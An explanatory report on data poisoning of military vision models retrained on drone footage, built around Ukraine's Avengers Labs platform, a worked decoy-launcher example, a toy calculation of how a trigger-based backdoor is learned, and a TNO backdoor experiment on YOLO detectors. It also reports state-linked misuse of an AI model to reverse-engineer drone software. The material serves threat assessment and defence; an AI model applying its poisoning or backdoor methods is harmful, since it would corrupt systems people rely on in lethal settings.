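# Data poisoning when military AI models are retrained on operational data

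## How fielded military models are retrained, and what data poisoning is

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the manipulator wants. It concerns armed forces because they increasingly retrain models already in service. For example, a drone may use a target recogniser, which is software that finds and classifies vehicles or people in its video. The drone keeps recording during use, and the force can train the next version of the recogniser on those recordings. Such *operational data* includes sensor recordings from real use, the model's outputs at the time, and any corrections operators made. A *retraining cycle* is one round of collecting, selecting and labelling this data, training on it, testing the new model and releasing it. This creates a risk because much of the new data shows the enemy, who can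 influence what the cameras record.

### Why forces retrain

Recognition models learn from examples, which go out of date quickly on a battlefield. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that recognition on Ukrainian drones now works at about 1 km on average in combat, up from 300 metres. It adds that the models need continuous real-world data to stay accurate as the enemy finds better ways to hide. Ukrainian teams also keep adding footage because fighting alters the landscape and Russian equipment changes, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told the outlet that tracking at night with a thermal camera is a different task from tracking in daylight and needs its own training and evaluation.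 A new camera can therefore be reason enough to retrain a model, even if the targets and terrain are the same.

Camouflage is the plainest recent case. In June 2026, Newdick's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* reported on Russian trucks in disruptive paint that appeared to be meant for machine vision. Todd Humphreys explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may fail to recognise them. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* relays doubts about the paint's effectiveness from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which also points out that paint patterns do nothing against thermal cameras. Even if the paint works, it may not work for long, since developers can train targeting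 systems to recognise the pattern, as Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Use WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage to Counter AI Drones* notes. That means collecting footage of striped trucks, labelling it and retraining the model.

### One retraining cycle, step by step

Ukraine's Avengers Labs shows most of the steps at full scale. It is a platform on which the Ukrainian defence ministry lets companies train models for drones and other unmanned systems on real battlefield data. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies built it and also makes DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. The US Navy retrains its undersea mine-detection models under a programme named Project AMMO.

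Retraining starts with recorded video. Euromaidan Press put the number of Ukrainian drones in the air at over 9,000, and the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors that feed the platform. The pilot chooses where to point a drone's camera, but the enemy controls much of what there is to film. A typical system then sends on the video with the current model's annotations, such as boxes around vehicles, class names and confidence scores, and any corrections the operator made.

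A person or a rule then has to select which footage to label, because there is too much to label all of it. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system separate from Avengers, gathers video from over 15,000 drone crews. Its founder told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored two million hours of video since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, an August 2026 announcement about Avengers Labs, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that most of the data comes from DELTA and that it keeps adding new data with practical value in combat, but does not say who judges that value. Elsewhere, a unit might flag an interesting clip, or software might forward the frames in which the model detected something. If only frames with a detection are forwarded,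 a vehicle that the model missed never reaches the training set, so the next model can't learn from it.

*Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect troops. This is sensible, but anonymising it may also remove the name of the unit that filmed a clip, which is one of the first things an investigator would want if the clip later came under suspicion.

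To label footage so that a model can learn from it, an annotator draws a box around each object in a frame and names it. Accounts differ on how much of the Avengers material is labelled. The ministry reports 5 million annotated frames, covering tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. The New York Times, as summarised in UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, describes over 5 million videos, many of them raw and thousands of them labelled. Both accounts may be true. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames make up about 56 hours of video, which a few thousand labelled one-minute clips would supply. Anyone judging the dataset should find out whether the frames come from such clips, because 56 hours of closely spaced frames hold far less variety than 5 million separate scenes.

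Another National Guard developer, "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that labelling, cleaning and training are always the most expensive and slowest parts of the work, and that in his experience the quality of data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model. The expense and delay make it very tempting to let the current model label the new footage. Labels made this way, called *pseudo-labels*, carry the current model's mistakes into the next one.

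At Avengers Labs, the companies train the models. A developer decides what the weapon should find, then picks thousands or tens of thousands of matching images from the platform's categories, which include tanks in winter and trucks at night. Training takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on encrypted cloud servers outside Ukraine. The companies can neither view the footage directly nor download it. This protects secrets, but it also means that the engineers who choose the training mix cannot check the images for anything odd, so vetting falls almost entirely to the ministry.

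The resulting model is then tested. Tests in the sandbox measure false alarms and missed targets. A representative of one company that already uses such a system in combat reported a false-positive rate below 5% during training, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026). The ministry says its own detector in DELTA, which it trained on the Avengers dataset, processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, day and night.

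A careful reviewer would not approve a model on the basis of either number. A rate measured during training is weak evidence of how the model will perform on next month's footage. The 70% figure comes without a test method, a false-alarm rate or a breakdown by target type. It is also hard to see how anyone could count *all* enemy targets, including those that neither the model nor a human noticed. Perhaps the ministry counts against targets that human analysts found in the same video, which would be a reasonable test but would leave out any targets that both missed.

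Once released, the model is installed on a drone's fire-control computer. A category on the platform, such as "tanks", becomes an option on the weapon's menu. The soldier selects it and launches the drone, which searches for matching targets on its own. According to UNIAN, most AI drone systems in use still require a pilot to confirm the target before the strike, though both Russia and Ukraine have used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones. Drones running the new model record footage during their missions, and the bounding boxes and class names the model assigns may be used as training data in the next cycle.

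### Who gained access in 2026

Ukraine opened this system to outsiders in stages. In January, its defence-technology cluster Brave1 and the American company Palantir set up a separate platform, the Dataroom, for training interceptor drones. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian firms could use it. In March, the government adopted a resolution that allowed foreign partners to train models on battlefield data. In April, Ukraine reached an agreement with Germany on DELTA data (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

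Britain became the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs with an agreement on 24 August. A month later the British and Ukrainian governments opened a competition for up to 12 British firms. By then more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the platform, and three products built with it were in use at the front, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Denmark signed an access agreement in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*. Ukraine charges nothing for the data, but companies must license the software they develop with it to Ukrainian forces.

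Under the published conditions, companies can join the platform only if they have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, do no business there, are not under sanctions and do not operate in occupied territory. These conditions restrict who may train models on the data, but not who could have influenced what went into it. Dozens of firms and several states train on the same collection, so a fault in it would affect more than one model. None of this is evidence of an attack, and the ministry, UNIAN and LB.ua mention none in their accounts of the platform.

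### A running example

The public figures on Avengers Labs are too coarse to calculate what a given number of bad images would do, so the calculations here use an invented example. A detector finds vehicles in drone video. Its owner holds 100,000 vetted images, which trained staff have checked along with their labels. Each month 5,000 new field images arrive from 20 sources, which are drone units with their own crews and cameras. One class the detector must find, mobile missile launchers, is rare and has only 200 vetted images.

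One month's intake is just under 5% of the enlarged training set of 105,000 images. If the owner keeps everything, field images make up three-eighths of the set after a year (60,000 of 160,000). The average source sends 250 images a month, which is only 0.25% of the vetted set but more than the total number of vetted launcher images.

### What data poisoning is

An adversary who poisons this detector's training data could want any of three results. The crudest is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything. Someone with access to the labels might swap "truck" and "tank" across thousands of images. This attack is the easiest to notice because it lowers the overall test score, and the owner will probably keep the old version in service. The adversary still gains, because the force has lost a month's update while its enemy's equipment and paint keep changing.

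An adversary may have a narrower aim, which is to make the detector miss chosen targets such as mobile launchers. The adversary either does not care how the detector performs on other targets or prefers that it perform well on them, so that nobody looks closer. The overall score would barely show this failure. If the test set has the same mix as the vetted images, launchers are 0.2% of it, and a detector that misses every launcher loses only 0.2 percentage points. A reviewer would see the failure at once in a separate score for launchers, if someone asked for one and the test set held enough launchers to make it meaningful.

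The remaining aim is a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the *trigger*, is present. The trigger can be an object, a pattern or something in the signal. For example, a backdoored detector might find launchers as reliably as before but miss any with a certain marking on the roof. Scoring launchers separately would not reveal this unless some launchers in the test set had the marking. The adversary can also leave the backdoor unused until it is worth using, so months of good performance in the field are weak evidence that it is absent.

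### What poisoning is not

*Evasion* fools a model during use without changing what it has learned. The striped trucks are an example of evasion, if the paint works at all, because the same model will recognise the truck again once the paint is washed off. A poisoned model keeps its fault in every drone that carries it until its owner retrains or withdraws it.

*Drift* is a change over time in the data that a fielded model receives, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a detector trained on summer footage starts missing vehicles when snow falls. Moving a model to another war has a similar effect. According to Slovo i Dilo, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that the Ukrainian data may be less useful in conflicts with other weapons and vehicles. Retraining is the usual fix for drift, so an owner cannot simply refuse new data out of fear of poisoning.

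Data can also be mislabelled without an adversary. A tired annotator might label a self-propelled howitzer as a tank. Such mistakes usually reduce the model's accuracy only slightly when they are scattered across a large dataset. But an annotator who misunderstands the instructions and makes the same mistake four hundred times can do as much harm as a saboteur, and the records look the same in both cases.

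### The decoy that becomes training data

These distinctions are tidy on paper. A decoy can run straight through them.

Suppose that the enemy in the running example sets out plywood launchers, and the current detector marks them as mobile launchers with high confidence. So far this is only evasion, which is an old tactic. CSIS credits AI software with countering decoys that deceive the human eye, but no detector will catch all of them. The crew that filmed the plywood reports a launcher. Because launchers are rare and the owner wants more pictures of them, the clip goes to the top of the upload queue. An annotator opens a frame in which the decoy is a few dozen pixels wide and already boxed and labeled "launcher", and accepts the label.

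If 25 such images get in, they make up 0.02% of the month's training set, which nobody would notice, but one in nine of the images in the launcher class. The next detector learns to treat plywood as part of a launcher's appearance. It may become more confident that decoys are launchers and worse at detecting real ones, depending on how much the two differ. If the owner also adds images from the same footage to the test set, each decoy the new model labels as a launcher counts as correct, and its launcher score goes up.

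By the definition, this is poisoning only if someone meant to influence the training data. The same 25 images would count as poisoning if the enemy built the decoys to spoil the next model. If the enemy built them only to draw fire, the attack was evasion, and the owner's own annotator added a labelling error.

An enemy who deliberately attacked along this route could not see which clips get selected, how annotators label them or when the next training run takes place. That is a fair reason not to expect precise results from decoys, such as a working backdoor. It is a much weaker reason not to expect damage, because decoys are already worth using to attract munitions, and any harm to the next model takes no extra effort.

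Whoever runs the retraining cycle needs to establish whether the object was a launcher, not what the enemy intended. The frame alone may not show this. A thermal image might, or a strike assessment that found splinters of wood, or a second flight two weeks later that found the supposedly mobile launcher in exactly the same spot. If the object was a decoy, the owner can keep the 25 images and label them "decoy", and they may be the most useful images of the month.

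## Tracing who can influence the data

The plywood launcher got into the training set without anyone breaking into a computer. A force that guards only its networks would miss it, as well as a bribed annotator or a bad batch of footage from a supplier. Before the model's owner can decide which new data to trust, someone has to list everyone who can change what the model learns.

### The threat assessment

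*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, advises the US Department of Defense to establish whether an enemy wants to interfere with an AI system, what the enemy could plausibly do to influence its outputs, how the defender could respond, and what resources each would need. This advice concerns attacks on a working model. For training data, the assessor has to work out what the enemy could do, and the resources required, at every step of the cycle, because different people control the camera, the upload, the selection, the labels and the store.

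The assessor starts by listing the steps of the retraining cycle as people actually carry them out, which may differ from the official diagram. If crews carry memory cards to headquarters whenever the data link fails, the cards and the driver belong on the list. For each step, the assessor asks who can change the data passing through, what access they need, how much it would cost them, how likely they are to get caught, and what trace the change would leave. The assessor should also check how long that trace is kept, because a log deleted after 30 days is little use if the model trained on the data comes out after 60.

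Counting the images that each person can influence also helps. In the running example, the average drone unit supplies 250 of the month's 5,000 images. If five annotators split the work evenly, each labels 1,000. Whoever writes the selection rule determines which images make up the 5,000 and which are discarded. These counts alone are a poor guide to harm, because 1,000 wrong labels scattered over the common classes may do less damage than 25 among the rare launchers. The assessor should therefore count these images separately for each class that the force must be able to detect.

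### Five routes into the training set

*Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025) lists sensors, communication links, and storage and labelling points as places to attack. Attackers can also target the selection of data for retraining.

| Route | Who can use it | Access and cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene (decoys, markings, staged movements) | Anyone the cameras can see, above all the enemy | No access to any system; the price of plywood, paint or fuel | None in the files, which are genuine; another sensor or a later flight may expose the object |
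| The signal (spoofed or replayed emissions) | An enemy with transmitters in range | No access to any system, but special equipment and some knowledge of the sensor | Conflicts with what other receivers picked up |
| The stored record | Intruders, administrators, anyone who handles the drives | Write access to a device, link or store; expensive from outside, cheap from inside | Log entries; a file that no longer matches an earlier copy |
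| The label | Annotators, their supervisors, anyone who can edit the label file or the instructions | A labelling account | The annotator's name; disagreement with a second annotator |
| The choice of what to keep | Crews, analysts who flag clips, whoever writes the selection rule | Control of an upload or a filter; very cheap | Almost none, unless someone keeps or at least counts the rejected footage |

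The last row is easy to overlook because nothing in the training set is false. If someone drops every clip of a launcher in snow, the remaining records are all genuine and correctly labeled, but the next detector will probably be poor at finding launchers in winter. An enemy can also influence this step from outside by using eye-catching decoys. If the annotators have time for 5,000 images a month, every decoy clip takes the place of a clip of something real.

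Signals matter most for radar and radio. Zhang and colleagues write that some transmitters can add false information anywhere in a radar image, and that this may deceive human analysts as well as software. They conclude that an enemy with such equipment has no reason to use subtle noise that fools only the AI. The same reasoning applies to poisoning a training set, because a human usually writes or confirms the label. But the technique requires very accurate tracking of the sensor, so it is much harder than putting up plywood decoys.

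Insiders may be able to alter records, labels and the selection of training data, and may already have permission to do so. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' training data. He considers recruiting an engineer on the other side the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Conti insists that this is not hypothetical, but his evidence is that over 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for an AI doctorate stay afterwards. This shows that there are people an intelligence service might approach, but not that anyone has poisoned data. The article can still show defenders how a hostile planner might think. Conti favours small distortions that build up gradually because they are harder to detect, so an assessor should work out how much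 data an insider could influence over a year as well as over a month.

A captured drone or ground station may hold a copy of the current detector, which the enemy can use to test which decoys fool it. If the device also holds working upload credentials, the enemy could submit recordings in the name of a trusted crew until someone revokes the credentials. The enemy can also steal the software without capturing a device. According to CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone*, a commentary on a September 2026 threat report by the AI company Anthropic, hackers whom Anthropic connects to a Russian state-linked group stole the software kit for a military drone's vision system and spent days reverse-engineering it.

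Anyone who handled a partner's or supplier's data before it was handed over could have influenced it. CNA also mentions an American company, Enabled Intelligence, which says it packaged more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage into a commercial dataset for military AI training. A buyer would have to ask the four questions about the crews, editors and annotators who worked on that footage, and the seller may not know the answers. Scraped footage is worse, because anyone who posts a video has some chance of influencing the software trained on it. The same threat report describes a small Russian team, probably freelancers, that trained targeting software on Ukrainian combat videos it had scraped and sorted into "enemy" and "friendly".

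The same questions apply to the starting model if outsiders trained it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), warns that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, so a fault that someone planted in one of those models can end up in classified work.

### The scene-only adversary

A *scene-only adversary* can change what sensors observe but cannot alter files, labels or training code. Any army within view of its enemy's drones has at least this much influence over its enemy's data. But a scene-only adversary cannot see which data the other side selects, how it labels them or when it trains its models.

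Some invented numbers show how many extra decoys the enemy might need because it cannot tell which ones will reach the training data. Say the enemy in the running example puts out 50 plywood launchers and drones film half of them, one clip each. The owner keeps a quarter of those clips, and annotators label four-fifths of the kept clips "launcher". That leaves 50 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5 clips. If each clip supplies five images, the owner has 25 false launchers, as many as in the earlier example. The other 45 decoys add nothing to the poisoning, but all 50 can still draw fire. If the enemy leaves the decoys out all month, it does not need to know the training date either.

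Not knowing what will go into the training set hinders the enemy much more if it wants a precise effect, such as a backdoor. To plant one, it must get the trigger into enough of the images that the owner keeps, under the right label, and it gets no report on whether this worked. The enemy can watch which decoys attract munitions, but from this it learns something about the current detector and the crews' judgement, and very little about the next training set.

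### How an honest analyst writes a false label

Annotators label what a frame appears to show, and a good decoy looks like a launcher. In the plywood example, the model and the crew had both labeled the decoy a launcher before the annotator opened the frame. Both had worked from the same video, so their agreement was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. To write "decoy", the annotator would have to overrule both on a hunch, while under pressure to move on to the next frame.

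A labelling team can give the same frame to two people and investigate any disagreement, but this may not catch a good decoy. Two careful people will agree on the false label, and their agreement will make it look more reliable.

This comes very close to *clean-label poisoning*, in which every label correctly describes what the record shows, so comparing labels with images does not reveal the poisoning. The label "launcher" fits what is visible in the frame, although the object is actually plywood. Signing the file at capture would not expose the problem either, because the recording is authentic.

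Disguise produces the opposite error. If the enemy disguises a real launcher as a timber lorry, an honest annotator labels it "truck", and the image becomes one more example that trains the next detector to ignore launchers. The enemy can also mislead the model when every label is correct. If it parks its launchers beside the same kind of bright tarpaulin for months, the annotators label the launchers correctly, but the detector comes to rely partly on the tarpaulins. It may then miss the launchers when the enemy removes the tarpaulins on the day of an offensive.

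### The radar precedent

Long before machine learning, armed forces limited what the enemy could record. Many radars have *war reserve modes*, settings that operators keep switched off in peacetime. An enemy that has never recorded such a mode cannot add it to the library that its warning receivers use to identify radars, and cannot easily prepare jamming against it.

In *The Battle with Data*, Whitty (2022), a US Marine Corps officer, proposes much the same for machine learning. The US military would log every occasion on which an adversary may have observed one of its systems, to estimate what training data the adversary holds. Units would then hide or vary their signatures, for instance by using hangars that block radio emissions, training only under suitable light and cloud, or slightly changing the shade of an aircraft's paint.

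Keeping a radar mode secret leaves a gap in the enemy's library. Whitty also raises the possibility of filling it with misleading data, by using simple and consistent camouflage so that the signature in the enemy's training data differs from the one its model encounters in operations. By the definitions used here, that is a poisoning attack by a scene-only adversary. The paint is cheap, but consistency is hard to maintain, since a single unit that drives around without the camouflage for a month reveals the true signature. The deception also won't work for long against an enemy that retrains often, because new footage shows the true signature once the fighting starts.

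### The dispute over likelihood

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their study covers only evasion, and it excludes decoys and attacks that require getting into a network. Some of its arguments for lower risk also apply to poisoning, but others suggest the opposite when applied to poisoning.

The study's best evidence comes from a test in which researchers fitted a Jeep with printed patches, patterns computed to confuse a detector, and filmed it from a drone. In an earlier digital trial, the patches had cut detection to nearly zero in all three models tested. In the real footage, they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Ukrainian drones now recognise targets at around 1 km. The same limit should apply to a backdoor whose trigger is a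 small marking, since a model cannot learn from a marking that the camera did not resolve. The limit does not protect against decoys, because they are as big as the objects they imitate.

Video also makes evasion harder. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in neighbouring frames are unrelated, which favours the detector. More video helps someone who wants to poison a training set, because only a few frames have to end up in the set and more footage gives them more chances.

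They also argue that an enemy often has cheaper and more practical options than a computed pattern. This is surely right, and it is a good reason to worry less about adversarial patches, but not about poisoning, because an ordinary decoy is one of those options and can reach the training set without further action by the enemy.

In one test, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots in radar images. Adding a reflector to each vehicle cut a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. They add in a note that enemy decoys could give the defender a dataset to train on immediately. Both points depend on the defender knowing what the images show, as the researchers did because they had added the reflectors themselves. A force that mistakes decoys for launchers and retrains on those images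 will teach its detector the mistake, and retraining faster will put the mistake in the field sooner.

Their advice to combine several kinds of sensor also applies well here, if annotators can see the other sensors' data. An enemy who fools a daylight camera with plywood has to do extra work to fool radar too.

Hershkovitz takes the threat more seriously. He calls poisoning a practical method, no longer a hypothetical vulnerability, and lists missed enemy forces and strikes on friendly troops among the possible results. His strongest point is that an adversary may not have to breach anything if it can put corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. This describes the scene-only adversary exactly. He also observes that a slow decline in a poisoned model's performance looks like natural drift, so the victim may never investigate.

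His conclusions go further than his military evidence supports. To show how a trivial object can activate hidden poisoning, he describes researchers who made vision models misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it, but that was an evasion experiment on unpoisoned models. He also cites Zhang and colleagues among his sources for what poisoned target recognisers could do, although they did not study poisoning. He may still be right about the danger, but his case rests on reasoning about access and on civilian examples.

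On 29 September 2026, RAND's European arm published *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office. It uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI in general, not only poisoning, might affect relations between states. Because it addresses a different question, it does not overturn the 2022 findings. According to the project summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, such attacks may shift the balance in favour of the offence, and the difficulty of telling an attack from an ordinary malfunction creates room for miscalculation. Scenarios can show why an attack would matter, but not how often to expect one.

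The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI brings no fundamentally new vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, though the consequences may be greater once forces depend on it. That argument fits a tampered database well but plywood decoys badly, because cyber defences have nothing to detect when every file is genuine.

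Experiments have not settled the matter, partly because most of them simplify real conditions. The Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER securing artificial intelligence for battlefield effective robustness* (2025), which describes an American military research programme, notes that researchers typically test poisoning and other attacks with far more control than a battlefield would allow. Another Marine officer, Strom (2021), set out in *Negative, suppression is VOID* to compare poisoning with evasion under one set of assumptions about the attacker, but he used simple models and simulated data rather than drone video.

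On this evidence, accidental or half-intended damage from decoys is the most likely form of poisoning for the detector in the running example, because it needs only an ordinary mistake by the owner. An adversary seems unlikely to plant a working backdoor through the scene alone. An insider could plant one far more easily, and the chance of that depends on how well the owner knows its own staff and suppliers. Neither RAND nor INSS can tell the owner much about this.

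### Documented incidents

The best-known civilian case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and after users fed it abuse, it began to post abuse itself. Microsoft took it down within a day. The users had no access to Microsoft's systems, so they were in much the same position as a scene-only adversary, but they had the large advantage that they could read Tay's replies and see at once what worked.

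MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a 2020 case closer to the plywood launcher. Someone uploaded many altered copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files. Some of the copies would not run but still received the family's label. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed because so many reports of that family arrived in a short time. The case shows that false examples can enter a shared pool of data under a plausible label, but it is much weaker evidence that any company's detector got worse as a result.

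Hershkovitz discusses Tay and three other cases, all civilian. In one, researchers corrupted the data for a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. In another, researchers showed that it was feasible to tamper with Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of web images. The third is the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in sources such as Wikipedia, from which language models may later learn. Of the four, Tay is the clearest example of outsiders changing how a deployed system behaved.

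There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military model's training data, but military AI errors have been reported. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system using signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article does not attribute the error to an attack.

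The lack of known military cases is very weak evidence that none have happened, because a real case could easily stay hidden. The victim would have to notice that the model had got worse, trace the fault to the data and conclude that someone had caused it deliberately. The victim would then have every reason to classify the finding, and the attacker would want to keep the method working. If each case had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 60% chance of hearing about none of ten cases (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). But secrecy isn't evidence that such cases exist, so the claim that poisoning is already widespread in war needs as much support as the claim that it never happens.

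Forces that retrain on shared data could start to fill this gap among themselves. RAND recommends reviews after significant incidents and better sharing of information with allies about threats, incidents and the difficulty of attribution. On a shared platform like Avengers Labs, the most useful report might be a routine record of which clips turned out to show decoys, which unit filmed them, and which models had already trained on them.

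## Estimating what one poisoned batch can do

Suppose that 50 staged images of launchers get into one month's data in the running example. If they show plywood decoys, and the enemy loses as many along the way as in the earlier calculation, it has to put out about 100 decoys to get 50 images into the data. Those images are 1% of the month's batch of 5,000 and 0.05% of the full training set of 105,000. They are also 20% of the launcher class, which grows from 200 images to 250 if no other launchers arrive that month. An official could correctly quote 0.05% to play down the threat or 20% to argue for a bigger vetting team. Which figure matters depends on what the adversary wants the model to do, because of how models learn.

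### What training adds up

During training, software runs labelled images through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce a total error called the *loss*. An image adds almost nothing to the loss when the model confidently gives the label on file, and a lot when the model confidently gives a different one. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the loss on a poisoned dataset as two sums, which in slightly simplified notation are:

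L(θ) = Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ; x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ)

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the error on one image. The left sum runs over n clean images x with their labels y. The right sum runs over m poisoned images x′ with labels y′ that serve the adversary. Training reduces the total and treats both sums the same way.

The sum over 100,000 clean images outweighs the sum over 50 poisoned ones when both depend on the same weights and pull them in opposite directions. A backdoor avoids most of that conflict, as a very simple detector can show.

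Suppose the detector gives each vehicle a launcher score s = a + v·t. Here a summarizes the vehicle's shape and size, t is 1 if a certain marking is visible and 0 if it isn't, and v is the weight the detector gives the marking. The probability it assigns to "launcher" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose also that v starts at zero and that a is 5 for an ordinary launcher, so p is 99.3%.

The poisoned batch adds 50 images of launchers that carry the marking and the label "truck". Each image's effect on v in training depends on the slope of its loss, (p − y)·t, where y is 1 for the label "launcher" and 0 for any other. The clean images don't show the marking, so their t is 0 and they have no effect on v. Each poisoned image starts with a slope of 0.993, and all 50 push v down. When v reaches −10, the detector gives marked launchers a 0.7% probability of being launchers. The total loss on the poisoned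 images has then fallen from about 250 to 0.3, while the loss on the clean images has not changed.

A real detector processes the marking with the same weights it uses for everything else in the picture, so learning the marking makes it somewhat worse on clean images, but the effect can be very small. When Wenger and colleagues trained face-recognition models with a quarter of the data poisoned, the loss on clean images followed almost the same curve during training as in models without a backdoor.

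An adversary needs a feature that the clean data lack or contain only rarely. If the simple detector's clean set already held 50 marked launchers with the right label, they would pull v the other way, and the detector would settle at 50% for any marked launcher. Adding clean images without the marking does little to hinder the attack, because each poisoned image moves v once in every pass through the data, whether there are 100,000 clean images or a million.

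Correct labels are a far bigger obstacle. If the marking is on a real truck and the label says "truck", the detector is already 99.3% confident in the right answer. The slope is 0.007 instead of 0.993, about 150 times smaller, because training has hardly any error left to attribute to the marking.

### Degradation and the TNO experiment

An adversary who wants to make the model worse at everything has to put wrong labels on ordinary trucks and tanks, and these compete with the right labels on very similar trucks and tanks. If n images of one appearance have the right label and m have the wrong one, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right label a probability of n/(n + m). The model therefore predicts the label that most of those images have, and 50 wrong labels scattered over 105,000 images will have no measurable effect. Even if every label in the month's batch were wrong, the vetted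 images would outnumber them 20 to 1.

The most relevant evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs comes from a team at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, that tried to plant a backdoor. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), named after the team's tool for finding tampered images, describes the experiment. The team gathered 1,456 public images of vehicles, containing 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They used these images to fine-tune two widely used pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10. In a chosen share of the training images, they digitally inserted a small square patch and changed the labels to "military truck", using a modified version of BadDet, an attack that other researchers had published in 2022.

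A successful attack would make a detector label vehicles in patched images as military trucks and handle all other images normally. The team scored the detectors on clean images with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with false alarms and misses. On patched images they measured the *attack success rate*, which is how often the model does what the adversary wants when an input carries the trigger. The ranges below cover the nine patch sizes they tried.

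| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4 to 86.0 | 17.3% to 28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0 to 75.1 | 35.0% to 52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9 to 92.2 | 5.2% to 10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9 to 86.1 | 17.3% to 39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6 to 76.7 | 37.1% to 49.5% |

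At 20% poisoning, which the team tested only on YOLOv10, the success rate never passed 10%. The highest rate, 52.2%, was for a YOLOv3 model at 40% poisoning, but that model scored only 71.5 on clean images, so anyone who tested it on correctly labelled data would have refused to release it.

It isn't clear that the patch caused the errors. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors often misclassified clean images as military trucks at a similar rate, and sometimes at a higher one. If a detector misclassifies 40% of patched images and 38% of the same images without the patch, the patch accounts for two percentage points. The team attributes most of the errors to the wrong labels, and the two sums support this. A relabelled tank still looks like a tank, so the detectors were learning from tank images of which a large minority were labelled as trucks. Success also showed no consistent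 relationship with patch size. At 30% poisoning on YOLOv10, one size reached 39.4% and no other passed 24.0%, which looks more like noise from a small dataset than an effect of the patch.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about degradation than about backdoors. It suggests that an adversary needs wrong labels on about a fifth of the training set to lower the overall score by a few points. In the running example, that is 21,000 images, more than the drones send in over four months. But if the owner trains each update on the new batch alone, the 100,000 vetted images no longer dilute the wrong labels, and 1,000 of them are enough to reach a fifth.

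The TNO result supports the claim that backdoors in military detectors are impractical less strongly than it appears to. The poisoning percentages are high partly because the dataset has only 1,456 images, so 20% is at most 291. The original BadDet experiment reached 48.5% and 75.7% on two large civilian datasets with 30% poisoning. Most of the TNO images also show large vehicles from ground level, and nobody attached a real patch to a real vehicle. The team says that settling the question would take larger and more representative military datasets.

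### Targeted failure in a rare class

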